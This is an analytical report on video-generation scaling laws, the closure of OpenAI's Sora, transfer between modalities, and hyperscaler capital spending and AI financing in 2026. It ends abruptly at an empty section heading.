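Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the scaling laws for text extend to other modalities. They trained transformers of different sizes, with different amounts of compute, on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, and fitted the results with the formula

L = L∞ + (C₀ ÷ C)^α.

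C is training compute, L∞ is the irreducible part of the loss, and C₀ and α are constants for each kind of data. The formula closely fitted every kind of data. α was 0.14 for video and between 0.10 and 0.19 for images, depending on their resolution and encoding. With an α of 0.14, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 28%.

These models predicted tokens one after another instead of removing noise, and their images were at most 64 pixels wide and high. The video came to about 100 hours at the same size. On images of 8 × 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters were already close to the lowest possible loss. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image models for recognition, accuracy kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had almost stopped falling. A small change in loss can therefore reflect useful information about what is in a picture.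 *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) later found power laws for an image generator that works from a coarse version of a picture to finer ones.

In 2024, Yin, Zhao and colleagues, several of them at Kuaishou, the company behind the Kling video generator, fitted a scaling law for video diffusion (*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*). They trained models with 17 million to 260 million parameters on 2 billion to 12 billion tokens, varying the batch size (the number of examples behind each weight update) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Video models were more sensitive to these settings than language models are. With fixed settings, the fitted law overestimated the best model size. With the best settings for each size, it predicted the loss of a model with 1.07 billion parameters to within 0.03%.

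At a budget of 10²² FLOP, the improved scaling law gave an optimal model size 39.9% smaller than the fixed-settings law did, with a similar loss. A smaller model needs less compute to generate each clip. The budget is close to what Meta used in its scaling experiments for Movie Gen, but Movie Gen's full training took more than 100 times as much compute, although Yin and colleagues describe the budget as the same as Movie Gen's. Their results come from small models at low resolution, and they did not test how resolution or frame rate changes the law.

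Besnier, Cao and colleagues tested the laws on one narrow kind of video in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (August 2026). They split 5,500 hours of dashboard footage into 2.5-second clips and trained more than 200 models from scratch, varying model size (from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters), the number of clips processed, the batch size and the learning rate. With longer training, the loss fell quickly at first and then leveled off, at a lower value for larger models. The best use of a growing budget was therefore to make the model larger.

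Besnier and colleagues then used the fitted law to predict the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times as large as any in the fit. The law predicted 0.0753 and the model reached 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. That percentage somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because most of the loss is irreducible. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had reached 0.0828, so the larger one achieved a little over 60% of the expected improvement. They think it fell short because they had to lower the learning rate to keep the large run stable.

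| Study | Data | Cut in reducible error from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Images | 21–35% |
| Henighan and colleagues | Video, 64 pixels | 28% |
| Yin and colleagues | Video, low resolution | about 30% |
| Besnier and colleagues | Driving video | 30% |
| Chinchilla, for comparison | Text | 29% |

Compute reduces the avoidable error at a similar rate in video and text, which is striking given the differences in data, networks and loss. But the two losses measure different things, so the value of a 30% cut in one can't be inferred from the value of a 30% cut in the other.

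Meta's experiments weakly support the similarity to language models. Meta trained models with 5 billion to 30 billion parameters and found that the best model size for each compute budget closely followed the scaling law of its Llama 3 language models. But these models were trained only on images, and the budgets ranged only from 10²² to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a doubling.

Besnier and colleagues also examined whether video models will run out of data. They cut the footage for a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55 but kept the amount of training the same, so the model saw each clip about 200 times. The loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. It was much worse with 5.5 hours of footage, repeated about 2,000 times. They suggest that repetition does little harm because the algorithm adds different noise each time. Larger models trained for longer would probably need more new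 footage.

### From lower loss to better pictures

Lower loss goes with better video, at least within one training run. Meta had people compare versions of Movie Gen Video saved at different points in the 768-pixel stage. They preferred the step-15,600 version to the step-10,200 version by a net 16 points, but preferred the step-37,000 version to the step-26,400 version by only 0.4 points, which is well within the noise.

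Fine-tuning on hand-picked clips then improved Movie Gen's overall rating by a net 35 points, as large as its lead over Gen-3 Alpha, and used only 512 chips at a time. A developer can therefore make video much more attractive by choosing training clips with care and good taste, which takes little compute. Some of the difference between competing products probably comes from how well developers choose these clips.

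Scale seems more important for physical consistency, which requires objects to keep their shape and move plausibly. In the driving study, models with fewer than 20 million parameters produced correct street layouts but did not keep objects consistent from one frame to the next. The 1.1-billion-parameter model's scene became incoherent after about 2.5 seconds, and only the 9-billion-parameter model kept the scene coherent for all five seconds of a test clip. The researchers chose these examples, which don't measure how often each model succeeds.

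Automatic measures give less clear results. Fréchet video distance compares the statistics of generated and real clips, and lower scores are better. Besnier and colleagues calculated it with two networks. Increasing the model from 1.1 billion to 9 billion parameters improved one score from 89.5 to 75.9 but worsened the other from 33.9 to 37.2. Meta had already found that this measure does not match people's judgments of quality, and used human evaluators instead.

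### Progress to late 2026

Resolution and clip length are easy to compare across years, although they say nothing about whether a video is any good.

| Date | Models | Resolution | Clip length | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | VideoGPT | 64 × 64 | not given | not given |
| 2022 | Imagen Video | up to 1280 × 768 | up to 5.3 seconds | not given |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen | 1920 × 1080 | up to 16 seconds | from a separate model |
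| Late 2025 | Ten commercial tools | mostly 1080p | mostly 5–20 seconds | in two of the ten |
| November 2026 | Leading models | not given | 15–30 seconds | standard |

Clip length roughly tripled in the two years to October 2024 and at most doubled in the next two. Growth probably slowed because attention needs more compute as clips get longer, and developers may also have preferred to use compute for sound and quality. The figures for late 2025 come from PCQuest's *Which AI Video Generator Fits Your Creative Brain?*, which included some versions that were already out of date. Those for November 2026 come from Sutter's *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

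Advertised video lengths are a poor guide to a model's capability because some include extensions. PCQuest lists ten seconds for Kling, but says users can extend a shot to three minutes, and lists 120 seconds for Veo 2. IBTimes Australia's *Top 10 Best AI Video Generators in 2026* (2026) lists a limit of 60 seconds for the newer Veo 3.1. A system that continues a clip from its last frames can produce a long video without having learned to keep a long scene consistent.

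The clearest change in the past year is synchronized sound. Meta needed a second model with 13 billion parameters to add effects and music to finished clips, whereas leading models now have sound generation built in. No comparable record of progress exists for text rendering or physical consistency. PCQuest gave ten tools the same prompt and found that Runway's Gen-4 became unstable during complex movement. By April 2026, IBTimes Australia was praising Veo 3.1 for accurate physics, but neither article includes measurements that could be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

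The IBTimes Australia list, an editorial judgment that is already several months old, put Veo 3.1 first, followed by Kling 3.0, Runway's Gen-4.5, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Luma's Ray 3.14. Sutter ranked models on November 13 by their ratings in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, where people choose between two clips without knowing which models made them. He reports that the order had changed greatly within a year and that a model with open weights was in the top three.

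Subscriptions in April started at about $7 to $10 a month for Kling, $15 for Runway and $20 for Veo. To convert these into a price per second, we would need to know how much video each plan includes. Developers who build on the models usually pay by the second, which is a better basis for comparison, but even this price can fall because a company accepts a lower profit.

### Why arena ratings cannot be compared with text scores

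On the usual Elo scale for Arena ratings, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)),

where A and B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating has no meaning outside the group of models that people compared.

Arena's leaderboards use different scales. In mid-October 2026, one version of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1507 for general text and another scored 1813 for building web pages, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of the rankings. The 306-point gap does not show that the model is better at building web pages. IT之家 warns readers not to compare leaderboards and adds that ratings reflect preference, not absolute ability, so a video rating should not be compared with a text rating either.

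Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly on specific qualities. Meta's evaluators preferred Movie Gen to Kling 1.5 by a net 4 points overall, equivalent to about 13 Elo points if ties count as half a win. Movie Gen led by 37 points on realism but trailed by 10 on the amount of movement, so a filmmaker who needed a fight scene might reasonably have chosen Kling despite its lower overall score.

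The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems for text because many models take the same tests, and most of the questions have right answers. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it could estimate a language model's compute from test scores, with an average error of about a factor of 2.2. It found no standardized benchmarks for frontier image and video models, so for video it had to rely on user preferences and the developer's resources.

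A time horizon for video would also need tasks with a known human working time and a clear standard for success, which are missing. Clip length cannot serve as the working time, because a person with a phone can film twenty seconds of an empty street in less than a minute, while twenty seconds of a historical battle can take a crew weeks. A fair test would give models and professionals the same commissions, record how long the professionals took, and have clients decide which videos they would accept.

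## Whether image and video spending speeds or slows general capability

Spending on image and video models can affect progress elsewhere in three ways. It uses chips and researchers that could have gone to text and code. It can also attract customers and investors whose money increases the total budget. Finally, when one network is trained on several modalities, what it learns from images may improve its performance on text, or the reverse. The competition for chips became unusually visible in 2026, when OpenAI closed Sora, the best-known AI video product.

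### The closure of Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024. Its most impressive feature, according to Fortune (2024), was how well it simulated the physics of motion. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reports that its creators, the researchers Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, wanted to build models that could simulate the physical world. OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024 and followed it in September 2025 with an app that let people put themselves into short videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

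By then interest was already fading. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and the number of users dropped from a peak of about a million to fewer than 500,000. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the product. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as April 26 for the app and September 24 for the service that let other companies build on the model. The Disney deal ended before any money changed hands.

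OpenAI's public announcement was four sentences long and had few details (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, the company cited its narrower focus and growing demand for compute. It said the Sora researchers would keep working on world simulation to advance robots that help people with physical tasks.

Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. They write that Anthropic was winning the market for such products, and that the Sora team was about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI canceled the run after working out the cost.

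Competition for chips was probably not the only reason OpenAI closed Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* points out that the closure also removed copyright and safety risks before a stock-market listing. Sora was losing money and users, and its best version ranked only 19th on one leaderboard, so OpenAI might have closed it even if it had had plenty of chips. But the company kept the image generator in ChatGPT, which fits the explanation that chips were scarce, because a picture takes far less computing than a clip.

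### What Sora cost to run

Reports of Sora's running costs range from about $1 million to $15 million a day. *Forbes* calculated the higher figure in the autumn of 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025). Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30 to generate. People had downloaded the app 4.5 million times by the end of October. *Forbes* assumed that a quarter of them posted ten videos a day, or 11.25 million clips costing $14.6 million. OpenAI declined to comment.

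Two of these inputs are plausible. Ten seconds of video from Meta's Movie Gen would cost about 90 cents in chip rental, not far below the assumed $1.30, and a quarter of 4.5 million is close to the peak of about a million users. The assumption that each of these users posted ten videos a day is doubtful, since many people open a video app mainly to watch, and OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day at the end of 2025. Spending $15 million a day would come to $5.5 billion a year, about a third of what OpenAI appears to have spent on all computing in 2025. The figure is best treated as a high estimate for the weeks after the launch.

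The lower figure, a loss of roughly $1 million a day, comes from Jin and Toonkel, who attribute it to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Total costs must have been higher, since a loss is costs minus revenue, but some later reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, present the $1 million as the cost. It is also unclear whether the loss included training or only the expense of serving users. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the amount is plausible. At $1.30 per clip, $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips a day, or about one and a half for each of 500,000 users.

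Converting the two figures into chips gives a rough estimate of how much Sora could have delayed OpenAI's other work. At $2.12 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for GPT-4.5, $1 million a day rents about 20,000 H100s and $15 million rents about 295,000. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so Sora would have used about 1% of its capacity on the lower figure and 17% on the higher. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, it would have made up for that loss in about four days on the lower figure and two months on the higher, which is roughly how long serving Sora's users would have delayed its other work.

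This calculation leaves out the researchers' time and the canceled training run, whose cost OpenAI has not disclosed. Jin and Toonkel write that video models are far more expensive to create than language models, but public estimates suggest that video models take less compute to train. During a shortage, even a few percent of capacity can be valuable, because a company cannot quickly buy more at its usual price.

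### Video revenue at MiniMax

Revenue from video can also help pay for a company's other models. MiniMax sells both language models and a video generator called Hailuo. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, and that this was about 40% of what the company spent on final training runs in 2025. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue that year.

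The 40% is approximate. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research and development compute spending, or $32 million, and $18 million would be 56% of that $32 million. The percentages may differ because the middle values of several uncertain estimates don't have to add up, or because the 40% is a share of operations rather than dollars.

These figures don't establish that video's share of the training budget was larger than its share of revenue. The cost interval is wide enough that video's true share of training could be well below its share of revenue. The two percentages also aren't independent, because Denain and Wu defend their estimate partly by pointing to Hailuo's revenue, arguing that companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most commercially.

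If MiniMax had spent the $18 million on language models instead, it could have roughly doubled the compute in their final runs, which cost about $17 million. It would also have given up a product line that brought in a third of its revenue. Whether video helped or hurt its text models overall depends on how much profit Hailuo made after the cost of generating clips and how much it attracted investors, neither of which can be determined from the revenue share alone.

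Video revenue probably matters less to a company that can easily raise money. Disney's $1 billion would have covered a loss of $1 million a day for almost three years, yet OpenAI gave up the deal because it could find other investors more easily than it could find more chips. A smaller developer with fewer investors might reasonably keep such a deal.

### What a model learns from several modalities

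Whether learning from pictures makes a model better at language depends partly on whether the model is trained to understand images or to generate them. Understanding means taking in a picture and answering in text, for example by reading a chart, while generating means taking in text and producing a picture. A developer can train a model to do one without the other.

Sora was a separate model built by a team that worked apart from OpenAI's language researchers, so its skills had little chance to carry over to the language models. Jin and Toonkel report that some OpenAI researchers were surprised by how many chips the Sora team received, given that video tools earned little and did not improve the language models. To find out whether skills can transfer, researchers have to train one network on both text and video.

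Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 such experiments with text, speech, images, code and other data. They converted everything into tokens and fitted the loss on an equal mixture of two modalities with the formula

L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − C + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one modality. C is the most that joint training can reduce the loss by using what the modalities have in common. The last two terms are the penalty for sharing a network, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the total number of tokens D increase. In a small model this penalty is larger than C, so joint training does worse than separate training. Beyond a certain scale, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call the competition barrier, C is larger and joint training does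 better.

"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" predicted that speech and text would stop competing within a model at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens to test this, did cross that barrier. Training it took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4.5's training compute, so speech and text should not compete in a frontier model. The paper extrapolated the barriers for other pairs, such as captioned images and text, but did not test them.

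In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models that take images and text as input and produce only text. The loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is training compute, almost the same as the C^−0.048 reported for the text-only GPT-3. Developers can therefore plan a model that reads images in much the same way as one that reads only text. The study did not test image generation, and similar rates of improvement do not show that training on images made the models better at language.

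Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula also has only one constant for the gain from combining two modalities, although one may help the other without benefiting much itself. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) therefore fits a separate coefficient for each direction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, measured the effect in each direction by training small models on 50 billion tokens of one kind of data and adding up to 200 billion tokens of another.

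| Data added | Effect on language | Effect on understanding images | Effect on generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better | Better |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Image generation | Neutral | Neutral | – |

Training on text even improved the generation of pictures without captions, so it did more than help the model follow instructions. The researchers attribute most of the small loss in language performance to the wording of image captions, which differs greatly from ordinary text.

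*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), another Meta study, found similar results. Adding 520 billion tokens of multimodal data to 520 billion tokens of text had little effect on the model's ability to predict text. The model did slightly better with uncaptioned video than with text alone, and worse with captioned images. On a less familiar collection of notes, every mixture did worse than text alone. The two Meta studies use similar methods and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

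These experiments show that adding visual data to a fixed amount of text does little harm to language. But a company with a fixed budget could use the compute for video to train on more text instead. Tong and colleagues' mixed models processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model. By the Chinchilla formula, another 520 billion tokens of text would have lowered perplexity by about 4%, whereas the visual data had little effect on language. The formula comes from different data, so the 4% is only a rough guide.

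Tong and colleagues answer that good text is running out. If they are right, a developer can't simply buy more of it, and video becomes a more attractive use of the same chips. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several earlier studies added plain text to captioned images, which changed both the mixture and the total amount of data, so they could not isolate the effect of pairing pictures with text.

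### Video models on untrained tasks

A video model might also develop general abilities of its own, as language models did by learning to predict text. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tested this on Google's Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze to a green one, and examined the video it generated. Across 18,384 videos, they found that it could outline objects, edit pictures, imitate buoyancy and solve simple visual puzzles, although Google had not trained it for these tasks.

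On mazes with a 5 × 5 grid, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google announced five months earlier. A success rate of 14% on each single attempt would be enough to reach 78% over ten, if attempts were independent and every maze equally hard. Ten eight-second attempts would cost about $10 at the estimated price of a Sora clip. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video generation to become much cheaper, as text generation has.

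Veo 3 could complete visual analogies that involved a change of color or size, but scored below chance when an object had to be reflected or rotated. It was worse than specialized programs at finding edges. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite instructions before Veo 3 receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve mazes and some other key tasks from the picture alone. When Gemini received mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on 9 × 9 grids.

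*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 with six videos per prompt and found only some potential for visual reasoning. The model often failed when the object it had to find was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Google has not published the training compute of Veo 2 or Veo 3, so we can't tell from the progress between them what more spending buys.

### World models and robotics

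Sora's researchers now work on world models, which predict how a scene will change after a particular action. A robot with a good world model could simulate several actions and choose the one whose predicted result came closest to its goal. Video is an obvious source of training data, since it shows how objects move and what happens when they collide.

Tong and colleagues tested the idea on robot navigation. Their model received four camera frames and a movement written as text, and predicted the next view. A planning program then used these predictions to choose a route. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved the routes more than adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data did. When they varied the share of navigation data in a 200-billion-token mixture, performance had nearly stopped improving once that share reached 1%. The model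 had apparently learned most of what it needed from general training.

However, predicting a camera view is much easier than using a hand. A video of somebody folding a shirt does not record the forces or joint movements involved. *SWAM* (2026) addresses this problem with a model that predicts both video and a robot's actions, trained on 47,000 hours of material from several sources. The model learns from ordinary video how language relates to moving pictures, but it needs demonstrations by people and robots to learn which actions produce which changes. Robotics developers therefore need to collect action data even if video models keep improving.

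### Which work depends on video spending

The view that video diverts compute is most relevant to programming, analysis and writing. Training on image generation neither helped nor harmed language ability in the Meta and Oxford experiments, so a developer that wants better code has little reason to pay for it. An analyst who forecasts progress in these areas from a company's total computing should exclude the share used for video. This correction is small for OpenAI in early 2026, unless the *Forbes* estimate is right. It could be larger for MiniMax, where about half of the spending on final training runs may have gone to video.

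Many office tasks, such as reading a scanned form, a chart or a computer screen, also require a model to understand images. Tong and colleagues found that models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images understood images better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. Video spending could therefore make models better at some of these tasks, but text also helped and takes less computing to collect and process.

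In advertising, film and some kinds of design, the picture or clip is the product, so spending on image and video models directly advances automation. OpenAI's exit removed one competitor from this market, but other companies had already overtaken Sora.

The evidence that video training leads to more general ability is strongest for vision and physical work. Tong and colleagues call text a "lossy compression of reality" and argue that a model also needs to learn from the visual world. Their experiments support this for navigation and questions about images, but the gain in predicting text was slight and disappeared on less familiar writing. Wiedemer and colleagues claim more narrowly that video models will become general-purpose systems for machine vision. Neither study found that video training makes a model better at programming or legal analysis. If video models do speed up automation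 beyond media production, the effect is more likely to appear first in warehouse and factory robots than in office software.

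## How long spending can keep growing

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so they can train larger models of any kind only if somebody builds more data centers. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. Analysts call these and a few other companies hyperscalers. Training budgets can keep growing as long as the hyperscalers keep raising their capital spending or developers can claim a larger share of the data centers being built.

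### Capital expenditure in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending in the four companies' quarterly reports. The total for the third quarter of 2026 was just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | July–September 2026 | First nine months | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $179 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $132 billion | $195–205 billion |
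| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $118 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $86 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $210 billion | over $515 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's nine-month figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures. It appears to include finance leases, which are similar to buying equipment on credit, whereas Amazon's plan covers only cash spending. IT-Online cites a lower figure, $175.7 billion, from the market analysts GlobalData. Under Amazon's plan, that would leave $44 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than half of what the company spent in the third, so it may well exceed the plan.

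In January the four companies' capex plans for 2026 added up to about $640 billion. Their third-quarter spending equals 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion that year. If they keep to their 2026 plans, their capex will have grown about 70% a year since 2024.

### What the capex pays for

Only a small part of this money pays for training frontier models. Some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cloud division accounted for only 65% of its third-quarter capex. Part of the spending on AI data centers goes into buildings. Alphabet put 35% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into data centers, which it expects to use for 7 to 40 years, and 65% into servers and network equipment, which usually last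 six years.

The companies also use many of their AI chips for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, which rents it to outside customers and runs Gemini for businesses. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, shares the other half with uses such as content recommendation. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its computing in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta has since moved more computing to frontier AI, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

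Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of that served users, but if the others resemble Anthropic, about two-thirds went to research, training and internal use, and final training runs took perhaps a tenth to a quarter of that two-thirds. Multiplying these shares gives roughly 3–8% of the world's AI computing power for all five developers' final runs, and probably less, since half is an upper limit. The estimate is very rough because it mixes shares of spending with shares of computing.

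Serving users could take a growing share of AI developers' chips. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them is growing about tenfold. Their informal analysis is summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but the estimate is their own, not Epoch AI's. Developers that cannot rent enough chips for both training and serving users will have to raise prices, turn customers away or train less. Capex can therefore rise by 70% in a year without training budgets rising as fast.

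### Cash flow and borrowing

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with the cash from their operations. Free cash flow is what remains of that cash after capex. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because it pays for a data center during construction but spreads the cost over many years when it calculates its profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion, but its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion.

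Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow that quarter. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion, and it spent $51.4 billion. The shortfall included a $5.2 billion European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), but would still have been almost $4 billion without it. Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion, its first negative quarter since it went public in 2012.

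Amazon's free cash flow worsened fastest. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion over the previous twelve months. The twelve-month figure fell to −$7.6 billion by the end of June and −$42.4 billion by the end of September, although cash from operations had grown by 29% in a year, to $168.3 billion. Microsoft was the exception, with positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion. It expects free cash flow to stay positive for the whole of its financial year, which ends in June 2027.

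In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it did. The five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

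The companies cover the difference from savings, loans and new shares. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the quarter, and Meta plans a new class of non-voting shares. Oracle, which is smaller and has more debt for its size, raised $43 billion in debt in its last financial year. It now says it will raise at most another $20 billion in financing for AI through its 2030 financial year, and expects its capex to peak this financial year and next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

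Alphabet could continue for some time without borrowing. It held $265 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, enough to cover shortfalls of $9.1 billion a quarter for seven years. But it plans to raise capex significantly in 2027, and one investor told CNA that a figure of $300 billion could scare the market. If Alphabet spent that much each year while its operations kept bringing in about $170 billion, its reserves would last about two years, and it could then come to depend on lenders. The reserves would probably last longer than that, because operating cash flow has been growing.

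### Whether financing will limit developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have much smaller businesses to borrow against. Anthropic's revenue was running below $9 billion a year when it announced an expansion in November 2025, and investors have since provided or promised nearly $50 billion in loans to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examines this case, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

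The larger loan, of up to $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and principal, and the lenders can have the machines sold if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

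Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion of debt has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. The difference comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate. The guarantee alone is worth less than that, because part of the difference reflects the guaranteed lenders' right to be repaid first. Still, some investors were willing to lend billions of dollars against little more than Anthropic's promise to pay and the resale value of its machines.

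Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

These loans are good evidence that a developer with fast-growing revenue can borrow far more than it earns, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because both sets depend mainly on guarantees from larger companies. Google's free cash flow has since worsened, and Anthropic has returned to an operating loss. The amounts borrowed would also have to grow. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, so 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, more than the four hyperscalers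 plan to spend in 2026.

In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS. Only 16% wanted companies in general to raise capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The managers had also reduced their holdings of technology shares by more than in any month since 2006.

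Total spending can keep growing even if one company cuts its own as predicted. Customers were more confident. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it. But the survey came before the third-quarter results, and many of the buyers expected to wait years for a return.

The bank UBS expects delays and mergers among weaker companies rather than a collapse, Asianet Newsable (2026) reports. Investors have been selling the debt of neoclouds, newer companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips, but neoclouds account for only about 8% of UBS's estimate of AI capital spending. UBS would change its view if AI developers' revenue growth slowed sharply or if larger investments stopped producing better models.

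Lenders seem unlikely to stop spending growth in 2027, but they could slow it by charging more. They would probably do so first for companies like Oracle and the neoclouds, from which OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computing power.

### How much more of the world's computing developers can take

Developers have so far been able to expand their computing faster than the industry that supplies them has grown. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by their power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%.

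They can gain share by outbidding others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This kind of growth has to end when there is nobody left to outbid. If the two companies start with 20% of world computing and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, their share after t years is

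20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t.

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. The result depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates.

| Growth of OpenAI and Anthropic | Growth of world computing | Years to a 40% share | Years to an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 | 7.6 |

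The limit is also closer if other developers grow as fast. Five companies that together start with 45% of the total would reach 100% in less than three years if they grew fourfold a year and the total grew threefold.

After that, developers could grow only as fast as total chip production. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, global AI capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep production growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, when it would equal roughly 7% of present world output. Epoch AI argues that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

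The world's stock of computing power would keep growing even if capital spending stopped rising, because the same money would buy better chips each year. If the stock tripled in one year and annual spending then stayed flat, the stock would double the next year and grow 1.7-fold the year after, with the rate gradually falling towards 1.49-fold (ignoring old chips that wear out). Frontier developers could then expand their computing power only much more slowly than they have recently, just as training runs approach their maximum useful length.

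### Power, memory and construction

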